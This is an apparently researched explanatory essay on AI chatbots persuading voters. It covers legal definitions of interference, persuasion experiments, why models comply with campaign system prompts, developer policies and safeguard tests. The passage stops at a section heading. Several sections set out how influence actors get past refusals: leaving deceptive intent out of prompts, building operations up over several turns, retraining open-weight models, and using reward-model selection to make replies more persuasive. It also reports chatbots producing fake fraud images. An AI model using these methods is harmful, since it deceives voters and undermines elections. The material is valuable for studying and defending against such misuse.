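# Election interference through AI persuasion: from the instruction to the vote

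## What is AI election persuasion, and what must happen before it changes a vote?

AI election persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change how people vote by presenting them with arguments. Researchers most often study written conversations between a voter and a chatbot whose operator has told it which side to take. Experiments since 2024 show that these conversations can shift political opinions within minutes. It is less clear whether they can change an election result, because several other things must happen between the conversation and the vote count, and most experiments don't measure them.

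AI election persuasion relies on language models, AI systems that write replies to the text they are given. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a vast body of writing, then train it further (post-training) to follow instructions. The same model can argue for either candidate, depending on its instructions, unless its training leads it to refuse.

A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. With each new message, the model receives the whole exchange so far, so it can respond to what the voter has just written. If the voter objects to an argument, the chatbot can answer the objection, which a leaflet can't do.

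Whoever deploys a chatbot can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply throughout the conversation and that the user usually never sees. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on American immigration policy in which the system prompt instructed the model to argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The prompt also instructed it to write at an eighth-grade reading level, acknowledge emotions, anticipate counter-arguments, and adapt to the participant's answers. The median conversation had about 100 words from the participant and 258 from the bot.

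### When persuasion becomes interference

An influence actor is anyone who uses a model to influence voters, whether a campaign, a company, a state, or one person. Much of what such an actor might do is ordinary politics. For example, a party might put a chatbot on its website, under its own name, to argue for its candidate, just as its canvassers do. AI persuasion becomes a problem when the actor hides who is speaking, deceives the voter, or takes direction from a foreign state, though countries set different limits.

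To commit foreign interference under Britain's *National Security Act 2023*, a person must act for or with a foreign power, use illegitimate means, and intend or be reckless about an effect such as interfering with how people take part in an election. Illegitimate means include misrepresentation, which covers lying about one's identity or purpose and presenting true information in a misleading way. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Open lobbying by foreign states remains legal, and the British government's factsheet on the offence, *Foreign interference*, describes it as "a welcome part of transparent international engagement". The Government of Canada's *Understanding foreign interference* makes much the same distinction between transparent advocacy and clandestine or deceptive acts.

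A foreign-run bot that posed as a retired nurse from Leeds would probably meet the British test, but the same bot under an embassy's name probably would not. The disguise may not make the bot any more persuasive, though. Chen and colleagues had their bot present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and the two versions changed participants' opinions equally.

American officials use the words differently. The National Intelligence Council, in *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), reserves "interference" for attacks on the technical side of voting, including registration, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results. It calls everything else a foreign government does to sway an election "influence". A covert foreign chatbot campaign would therefore count as interference in the UK but as influence in the US. Its legal position is also less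 clear in the US. The Brennan Center, in *Foreign Influence vs. Foreign Interference in Elections* (2026), explains that the First Amendment bars the government from limiting Americans' access to information, whatever its source. Prosecutors can instead charge crimes connected to the speech. In 2024, for example, the Justice Department charged two Russians with laundering money through shell companies to secretly fund an American media firm.

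Openness is no defence, however, when foreign nationals spend money on an election. The rules on the Federal Election Commission's guidance page *Foreign nationals* forbid them to spend on any American election or to take part in anyone else's decisions about election activity. Lawful permanent residents are exempt. All these rules require a foreign connection, so they would not cover a domestic group that ran the same disguised bot, however badly it deceived people, though other laws might.

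Some threats to elections don't involve persuasion. A message with the wrong polling date can lose a candidate a vote without changing the voter's preference. Hacking targets election systems. The Brennan Center counts Russia's 2016 break-in to election board systems as the only confirmed interference in a recent US election. A fabricated photograph is false evidence. A persuader might use one, but it misleads people at a glance, without an exchange of arguments, and the experiments on persuasive chatbots don't measure its effect.

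### The chain from instruction to vote

In a hypothetical case, a group that supports a council candidate named Okafor sets up a chatbot twelve days before the election.

1. An actor gives an instruction. The group's system prompt tells the model to find out what each voter cares about and then persuade them to choose Okafor.
2. The model follows it. It could have declined, or set out both candidates' records evenly. Here it opens by asking what the council should fix first.
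3. A voter receives the message. Dana, who leans towards Okafor's opponent Reed, sees a link to the bot under a post about bus fares and taps it, mostly out of boredom. She types that she takes the night bus home and that councillors are all the same. The bot replies that Reed voted to cut the night bus and Okafor voted to keep it.
4. The voter accepts it. Dana types that she had no idea, and that this changes things. She might just as easily have answered that the budget left Reed no choice.
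5. The change lasts and becomes a vote. For twelve days Dana hears from Reed's campaign, from her sister and from the local paper. She has to go on caring about the bus, and then she has to turn up.
6. Enough votes move to matter. If Okafor loses by 900, Dana's vote made no difference to who governs.

The votes gained equal the number of people who see the link multiplied by the rate at each later step. To use made-up numbers, suppose 100,000 voters see the link, 1 in 100 starts talking to the bot, 1 in 20 of those decides to support Okafor, and half of these supporters still feel that way on election day and vote. Okafor gains 25 votes. Doubling either the bot's persuasiveness or the number of conversations would raise that to 50. If these voters would otherwise have chosen Reed, each one shifts the margin by two, because Reed also loses a vote. Persuasiveness alone is therefore a poor guide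 to a bot's effect on an election.

### Receiving and accepting

The middle of this chain comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his theory, a person must first receive a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and only then accepts or rejects it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages, but they are also better at noticing and resisting those that clash with their own leanings. People who pay less attention should be easier to persuade if they receive the message.

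The evidence for that last part is shaky. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested the theory on Canada's 1988 election, which parties fought almost entirely over free trade with the United States. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, against 30% in the least aware third, as Zaller would predict. But among voters who had received the parties' messages, the more aware were no more likely than the rest to judge those messages by their prior leanings. This was only one election, and its campaign was unusually intense, so perhaps everybody had worked out which side they were on.

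The distinction between receiving a message and accepting it is useful for understanding chatbots. Chen and colleagues point out that almost all research on persuasion by language models starts after reception, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation. These studies therefore estimate only whether people accept a message once they have received it.

Zaller also argued that people seldom hold fixed opinions on specific issues. When asked, they form an answer from whatever is uppermost in their minds. If Dana is surveyed straight after the chat, that will be the night bus. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) drew on work by Gabriel Lenz to argue that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on issues but give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." If so, a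 voter can sincerely accept an argument and still vote as before.

### How researchers measure an effect

The standard tool is random assignment. Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people online and let chance decide who talked with the bot and who watched a video about something unrelated (the placebo). Since only chance separates the groups, they should be alike on average beforehand, and the persuasion effect is simply the difference afterwards:

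effect = average answer in the conversation group − average answer in the placebo group

On a five-point scale averaged over three immigration questions, the difference between the chatbot and placebo groups was 0.363 points straight after the conversation. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who came back, it was 0.206. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support for the policy, and they moved by 0.349 points at first. The difference between the video and the chatbot was well within chance, so the chatbot's effect looks ordinary compared with that of a good video.

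The same effect can also look larger or smaller depending on the unit. On the tuition question alone, the researchers also measured the share of people who expressed any support. The conversation's effect on that share was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 after five weeks. Other studies use ratings from 0 to 100, and a shift of 0.363 on the five-point scale is equivalent to roughly 9 points on that scale. To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30, a 3-point shift is 0.1 standard deviations.

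A voter's rating of a candidate can shift without changing their vote. Suppose Dana rates Okafor against Reed on a scale where voters above 50 choose Okafor. If her rating rises from 30 to 40, she still votes for Reed. A neighbour who moves only from 49 to 51 switches to Okafor. An average shift of 3 points could therefore mean that nobody switched or that many people did, depending on how many started near 50.

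Asking people how persuasive a message seems is an unreliable way to measure persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing its 2024 risk rating of the o1 model mainly on such judgements, since earlier research finds that they rarely match which messages actually change minds.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Any claim about AI persuasion needs a comparison with existing campaign messages, which individually have very little effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), ran 59 experiments over 29 weeks during the 2016 US presidential race. They showed 34,000 people either real campaign advertisements, drawn from a set of 49, or a car insurance commercial. On average, one advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, and the change in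 vote choice was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers looked for conditions that changed these effects and found hardly any. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and effects were similar in swing states and elsewhere. A later correction, *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, leaves the averages unchanged and puts the largest weekly estimate at 0.432 scale points, some of which will be due to chance because each weekly sample had only one or two thousand people.

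A difference of 0.05 points on a five-point scale equals a little over 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an American experiment in which a conversation with a chatbot moved candidate preference by 2 to 3 points. The two questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the chatbot's effect was about twice as large, not ten times.

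Those results come from surveys of people who had agreed to watch, whereas Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, studied real campaigns. They pooled 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, then added nine of their own with a national canvassing organisation. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Their best guess from the earlier studies was one voter persuaded in 800, and the most optimistic reading was one in 175. The canvassing results are the most informative because canvassers had just spoken with the voters and knew they had received the message, so the contact failed because voters did not accept it.

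Timing explains part of this. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before the election and researchers surveyed them immediately, the average effect was about 2 percentage points, but it had disappeared by later surveys. The kind of contest also matters. In ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, contact had an effect of about 3 points. In primaries the average was 4.5 points, but the margin of error included zero. The tuition question that Chen and colleagues used is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, so its 13-point result is a poor guide to how many people a bot could move from one party's candidate to the other's.

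Kalla and Broockman report an exception in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017). Their partner organisation, Working America, ran experiments early in the campaign to learn which voters could be persuaded, then concentrated on those people. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting.

Persuasion can be strong in total even when each message has little effect. Cunningham (2023), in *The Paradox of Small Effects*, notes that careful studies keep finding that media and peers barely move anyone, yet attitudes to religion, race or family size differ enormously between countries and generations. Genes change too slowly to explain these differences, and economic circumstances do not seem to explain them either, since migrants often keep their attitudes for decades after their circumstances change. Cunningham's explanation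 is that people are exposed to millions of small influences, while an experiment tests only one advertisement out of a lifetime's exposure. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, which measured the effect of one more ad on top of a campaign that had aired hundreds of thousands. They add that viewers in swing states, who see far more ads, responded about as much as anyone else, which suggests that the effect of each extra ad does not shrink quickly as people see more of them.

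But small effects add up only if they last, and Cunningham lists a long half-life among the conditions. The early persuasion in Kalla and Broockman's data did not last until election day. Another condition is that people respond to the average of what they hear rather than the total amount, which would mean an influence actor has to supply a noticeable share of the political content a voter hears. One chat about a night bus is a tiny share of what Dana hears in a year. An assistant she consulted every day would supply a much larger share, and an experiment with a single conversation cannot measure the effect of that.

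## Why does a model agree to persuade voters, and when does it refuse?

The Okafor bot can reach Dana only if the model behind it follows its system prompt. The model probably would, because developers train language models to do what people ask, and arguing for a council candidate looks like any other writing task. Models refuse some political requests, but mostly those whose wording reveals a harmful purpose. A system prompt can ask for a persuasive chat with a voter without such wording.

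### How a model comes to follow instructions

In the first stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a passage. The passages include speeches, leaflets, opinion columns and many arguments between strangers, so the model learns how people make a political case. At this stage, though, it only continues text. Given the line "Write a speech for Okafor", it might continue with "Write a speech for Reed", because lines like that often appear in lists of school assignments.

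Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with example conversations in which an assistant does what somebody asked, and train the model to reproduce the assistant's side. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that the models receive a conversation as a list of messages and write only the assistant's part.

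Human preferences come next. People look at two replies to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score. In the standard method, the scores r_A and r_B of two replies predict the choice between them:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, people should pick A about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. Since people generally prefer a reply that does what they asked, this makes the model more likely to comply.

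The same process produces refusals. For some requests, the developer ranks a polite refusal above a helpful answer, and the model learns to refuse requests that resemble those examples. Its response to a request unlike any of them is hard to predict. Developers can train political even-handedness in a similar way. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes "character training", in which the company rewards replies that reflect chosen traits, including treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

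The system prompt gives the model a role and a goal in ordinary language, without further training. The model reads it before anything the voter types. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules above all other instructions, followed by its system messages, the instructions of the developer who built the application, and the user's requests. Guidelines that developers and users can override come last.

In this ranking, the group that built the Okafor bot is the developer and Dana is the user. If the group instructs the bot to argue for Okafor and Dana asks for a neutral comparison, the group's instruction normally takes priority. OpenAI justifies giving developers this latitude partly by arguing that an application that restricts its users too much should lose them to a rival. That reasoning applies less well to a campaign bot than to a shopping assistant, because the campaign bot's builders want Dana's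 vote and have little need for her to keep using it.

Political neutrality is a weak default in Claude. Anthropic includes instructions on neutrality in the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer app, but a group that builds its own bot on the same model writes its own system prompt and can leave those instructions out.

### One request, three senders

Suppose a model receives this request: "Make the strongest case for Okafor over Reed. Keep it friendly and answer objections." A student preparing for a debate, a campaign volunteer or a foreign intelligence officer could have sent it. The model can't tell which from the wording, and it can't rely on the sender's explanation, because the officer could claim to be a student.

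OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* that when a developer connects to a model through the company's programming interface (the API), the model cannot tell whether a separate person is at the other end, or what that person sees of its replies. The case for Okafor might go straight to Dana's phone or into a seminar paper.

Whether persuasion counts as interference depends mostly on facts about the sender. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". A model that sees only the request can't check the sender's identity or intentions. Some requests reveal a deceptive purpose, such as one for different complaints about Reed from forty fake residents. But a careful influence actor can leave the deception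 out of the prompt and add it later by posting the link from an account with a false name.

Investigators therefore look beyond the text. The Russian case began with AI-written social media posts, which led OpenAI to a website with misattributed academic work and to attempts by the operators to hide their location. OpenAI then banned the accounts. A model answering a single prompt would not have seen any of that evidence.

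Misuse is also rare compared with everything else people ask, which makes it harder to find. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations, or about five in a sample of that size, included requests that broke the company's election rules.

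When violations are rare, most of the conversations an automatic filter flags can be innocent. Suppose that 20 of a million conversations are violations, and that a filter catches all 20 and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the innocent ones. A real filter would probably do worse, but even this one would flag about 1,020 conversations, of which roughly 1,000 would be innocent. If the company blocked everything flagged, it would turn away about 50 legitimate users for every violator.

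The 0.002% also includes only violations that someone could recognise. An Okafor prompt with nothing suspicious in it would not be counted, whoever sent it. The political shares come from the consumer app, while a group that wanted a bot to persuade voters would more likely use the programming interface. After the election, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) again described misuse as rare, although more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. The same limits apply to its finding about misuse.

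### How often models comply

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots assigned to persuade people about a policy agreed to do so in 100% of conversations. The study, run in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 with paid participants. In each conversation, the chatbot's task was to argue either for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition or against raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

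The models agreed to persuade without any clever wording. In half of the conditions, the prompt asked the chatbot to persuade the person and gave no advice on how. The other prompt told it to rely on information. The chatbot made sustained arguments, writing 614 words in the median conversation to the participant's 68. The same four models argued for a left-leaning position on one issue and a right-leaning position on the other, which suggests that the political side doesn't much affect whether a model complies.

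Both tasks concerned policies, though, and a model might be warier of named candidates. That seems unlikely to matter much, since other researchers have run candidate experiments without trouble. Vargiu and Nai's chatbot argued about candidates, and Chen and colleagues describe 2025 work by Lin and colleagues that used 12 models across three elections. But a successful experiment doesn't show how often models refuse, and the 100% figure comes from only four models from 2025 and two policy questions.

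*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal et al., 2025) measured models' willingness to persuade on topics where a refusal would be easier to justify. One model tried to persuade a second model that played a person, and an automated evaluator judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. The topics ranged from ordinary controversies to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. Many models often tried to persuade even on the harmful topics. A model that will argue for a conspiracy theory would probably also agree to argue about something as ordinary as a bus timetable.

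Models can also be tested against their developers' own published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models, using a second model to judge each reply. In the main comparison, the judge came from the same company as the model being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation. Developers have since replaced both models, but the results are a reason not to treat a published rule as a description of what a model does.

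### What the developers forbid

OpenAI has the stricter rule on campaigning. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits using its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This applies to honest messages as well as deceptive ones. Campaigns may use the tools for work that a person directs, such as internal briefings, translation, planning and everyday writing. The company also bans political advertisements on its platform, election interference, efforts to discourage voting, and deception about whether AI produced something.

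Anthropic's rules are mainly about deception. Anthropic forbids using Claude for deceptive campaigning, voter fraud, tampering with voting systems, faking digital content to sway political debate, or making misleading claims about how to vote. It treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request.

An Okafor bot that openly named its sponsor and chatted with thousands of voters would therefore break OpenAI's rule. Whether it would break Anthropic's is less clear. The bot isn't deceptive, but Anthropic kept a ban on voter targeting when it relaxed its ban on campaign material in 2025, and a bot that tailors its case to each voter might violate that ban.

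In June 2026, Tech Policy Press compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements on the midterms with Google's elections page, which mentions generative AI several times. It found no public statement on generative AI in the midterms from any other major platform, a group that would include Meta and xAI. These companies have general terms of use but hadn't explained how those terms would apply to the election.

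A usage policy binds the customer, but the model might not enforce it. OpenAI's ban depends on scale, and a single conversation looks the same whether the bot is having one or ten thousand of them. A group could therefore break the rule without getting any refusals, so the company has to find these violations by looking at accounts and traffic.

The *Model Spec* is closer to the model's behaviour, because OpenAI trains its models to follow it. The 2025 version includes a red line against using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. An earlier version also had a rule specifically about politics, which Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes as a ban on facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views and lists among the platform rules, then the highest level.

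OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The reorganisation probably affects political persuasion little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

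Much therefore depends on how "manipulation" is defined. In its election statement, OpenAI describes a model designed not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge a user in some direction. The Okafor bot told Dana that Reed had voted to cut the night bus but left out the state of the budget. On a strict reading, the bot concealed a relevant fact, though such omissions are ordinary in campaigning. The company presents objectivity as ChatGPT's default, which leaves room for a one-sided bot if someone asks for one, and GPT-4.1 argued one side of the minimum wage debate whenever the researchers told it to.

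### What the safeguard tests found

The most detailed published results come from Anthropic, which in April 2026 reported a test with 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. A model could fail by helping with a harmful request or refusing a legitimate one, so refusing everything would have scored 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but about one prompt.

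These scores show that the models can sort requests when the wording reveals the purpose, but they don't cover requests whose wording leaves the purpose unclear. Even an openly one-sided chatbot for a candidate may well count as legitimate.

The models did somewhat worse in simulated conversations that built up an influence operation step by step, with fake personas, fabricated content or coordinated amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Each message in these conversations can look harmless even when the whole plan does not. An influence actor can also keep trying, which makes 94% less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 46% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic adds monitoring after release that should catch some persistent offenders.

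Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a multi-step influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' ability, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged they would still need substantial human direction.

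Outside testers got worse results when they asked for fabricated material instead. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a report by Toluse Olorunnipa in The Atlantic on tests that election security researchers ran that summer. Several chatbots produced realistic photographs of invented election fraud, and chatbots also made fraudulent government documents and fake videos of officials. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its tools now turn requests for pictures of election interference into cartoons.

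Those tests concern fabricated evidence, so they don't measure how often models refuse to hold persuasive conversations. They do suggest that refusals may be unreliable there too. Several chatbots made a photograph of a man stuffing a mailbox with ballots, which is much easier to recognise as a problem than a friendly message about bus fares.

### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities to test for and set thresholds at which the company must take extra precautions. They disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI used to rate its models on persuasion, but in April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the risks it assesses before release and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead.

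Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the downgrade a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models). It also cited an anonymous AI safety researcher at another organisation, who found it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service and added that the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

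A bot's effect on an election is hard to predict because it depends heavily on how many voters talk to it, which no laboratory test can measure in advance. But a developer could measure how persuasive the bot's conversations are before launch, using an experiment similar to the one Chen and colleagues ran on seven models with 19,145 participants. Terms of service help only against violators the company can identify, and the Okafor prompt shows how hard they can be to identify.

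Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. It applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Because the threshold concerns severe, large-scale harm, manipulating a single council race would fall far below it. A model could also be good at political campaigning without reaching it.

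### Why open-weight models limit what refusals can do

Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model. When a group uses Claude or ChatGPT, its requests pass through the company's computers, where filters can flag them and staff can close the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, in which case the developer sees no requests and has no account to close.

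An open-weight model's files include the refusals its developer trained into it in post-training, but anyone who has the files can weaken those refusals with further training. An influence actor may not even need to do so, because Kowal and colleagues found that open-weight models, like closed ones, were often willing to persuade on harmful topics. A model probably wouldn't refuse to write an argument about a night bus in the first place.

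An influence actor doesn't need the most persuasive model. Even the weakest of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 changed more minds than a human advocate's short video did. A refusal by one company's model can delay the actor, and the company's monitoring can expose an operation, but neither stops an actor who is willing to switch to a somewhat weaker model and run it privately.

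## What makes a model's arguments persuasive, and are they true?

Language models seem to persuade people mostly by giving them a lot of information that supports one side. A model's size matters less than how its developer trained it and what its operator tells it to do. Personal details about the voter add very little. Most of the information is accurate, but the methods that make a model more persuasive often make it less accurate.

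Much of the evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which the journal Science published in December 2025. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), ran three survey experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political positions. The experiments involved 42,357 people, many of whom participated more than once, so they took part 76,977 times in total.

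Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. One such policy was that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more. The researchers then assigned a model and a set of instructions at random. The model argued for a fixed position and was told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, though the consent form had warned participants that they might talk to an AI. After an average of seven turns and nine minutes, participants rated the policy again. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or office work.

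The average persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points further than the control conversation, close to the roughly 9 points that Chen and colleagues' immigration chatbot achieved in the United States. The experiments were large enough to show which changes to the chatbot make it more persuasive and by how much.

### What each change adds

The table gives Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

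| Change | Compared with | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation | A 200-word message by the same model | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Ten times more computation in the first stage of training | A smaller model | 1.59 |
| A reward model choosing each reply (open-weight models) | The same models without it | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing each reply (commercial models) | The same models without it | 0.63 |
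| Training on successful conversations | The same models without it | 0.26 (within chance) |
| Giving the model details about the person | The same models without them | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | Telling it only to be persuasive | 2.29 |

Conversation had the largest effect in the table. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further in conversation than with a written message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. A follow-up survey of GPT-4o's participants a month later found no clear advantage. The conversation still had an effect of 3.17 points and the written message 3.00, though the sample was too small to rule out a remaining advantage of a point or two. Still, an influence actor who starts early might do nearly as well with a good leaflet, which is much easier to put in front of a voter than a nine-minute conversation. The Okafor group has only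 twelve days, and the experiment didn't measure opinions twelve days after the conversation.

Among the open-weight models, persuasion rose fairly steadily with scale. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), moved people by 1.24 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The largest, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.70. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points, so a hundredfold increase adds only about 3.2.

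The researchers had given most of these open-weight models identical post-training, so the models differed mainly in size. Commercial models differ in both size and post-training, and among them size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the later one was 3.50 points more persuasive. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much bigger. An ordinary update apparently increased the model's persuasiveness by more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation, though OpenAI may not have intended this and outsiders can't see what it changed.

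### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

The reward model in these experiments works on the same principle as the ones developers use in post-training, but it predicts changes in opinion instead of which reply people would prefer. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect conversations whose results are known. The researchers used 56,283 from their first experiment, each with the participant's opinion before and after.
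2. Divide them. The first turn is one training example, the first two turns are another, and so on.
3. Train the predictor. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to read each partial conversation and predict how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. They also had it predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop it from memorising quirks of the training data.
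4. Draft several replies. In a live conversation, each time the participant writes something, the persuading model drafts at least 12 possible replies.
5. Send the best one. The reward model scores every draft, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score.

The persuading model itself doesn't change. All of the gain comes from choosing among things it might have written anyway. Suppose the drafts vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with how persuasive the drafts really are. If both follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of 12 drafts should beat an average one by about

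gain ≈ 1.63 × r × s

With 20 drafts, the number the researchers used in their third experiment, 1.63 rises to 1.87, so extra drafts soon add little. The method can also fail if a model drafts nearly the same reply 12 times, because s is then close to zero and there is nothing to choose between. The researchers suggest that this is why commercial models gained only 0.63 points, since their post-training may make their replies more consistent.

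The researchers also trained the open-weight models to imitate the persuader's side of about 9,000 conversations in which people had moved further than expected. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps many of those conversations had succeeded because of the participant. The researchers adjusted for traits such as age, ideology and trust in AI, but some people are ready to change their minds on a given day, and a model learns little from copying what they were told.

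The reward model's most worrying effect was on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. Llama moved people by 5.93 points on its own and by 8.97 when the reward model chose its replies, slightly more than the 8.55 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the same experiment. An influence operation could therefore run a model privately without losing much persuasive power.

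The reward model, however, was a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers trained and ran through OpenAI's service, so a much larger model selected the small model's words. Anyone who copied the method exactly would send every conversation to OpenAI and lose the privacy that made the small model attractive. An open-weight reward model might work as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

The actor would also need training data: tens of thousands of conversations, with each participant's opinion measured before and after. If each conversation took 15 minutes and participants were paid £12 an hour, 56,283 of them would cost about £170,000. A government or a national party could afford that, but the Okafor group probably couldn't. Telling the model to use facts and evidence costs nothing and adds about as much persuasiveness as the training.

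### Does it help to know the voter?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI models only slightly more persuasive, though fears about AI persuasion often centre on it, partly because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy whose claims about targeting individual voters in 2016 were widely publicised. They tested three methods. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons. The other two used personal information to train the persuading model or the reward model, adding details such as age, education, party and political knowledge. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point.

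Salvi and colleagues (2025) seem to have found a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that the participant moved closer to its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without them, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human.

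The 81% measures how often GPT-4 did better, not how far opinions moved, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.43 points. If two debaters are equally persuasive, each does better half the time. Raising the odds by 81% turns that 50% into 64%, with a margin of error from about 56% to 72%. The 81% also comes from comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model that had the details with the same model without them, which is the fairer test of what the details add.

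The type of conversation probably matters too. Salvi and colleagues assigned people a side at random and ran the debate in fixed rounds, so a participant's arguments might reveal nothing about their own views, and a profile could give GPT-4 new information. In an ordinary conversation, people volunteer such information. Dana mentions the night bus in her first message to the Okafor bot, and any chatbot can use that without a profile of her age or party. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds when the model can already adapt to what the person writes, and that adaptation could still matter a great deal.

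In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) report two American experiments in which AI messages shifted opinions, but neither tailoring the message to the reader nor letting the reader interact with the AI worked much better than one generic message. The tailoring result is compatible with the British one, because an effect of 0.43 points is very hard to detect. Judging by the spread of answers in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, an experiment would need roughly 40,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

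The two studies do disagree about interaction. A 3-point advantage should be detectable with about 900 participants, so sample size is a less convincing explanation for this disagreement. The studies also used different models, issues and instructions. Perhaps a conversation persuades better than a written message only when it contains more information.

Personalisation therefore seems to make arguments slightly more persuasive. An influence actor who already holds data on voters might as well use it, but the gain is a poor reason to collect the data.

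### Is it the information that persuades?

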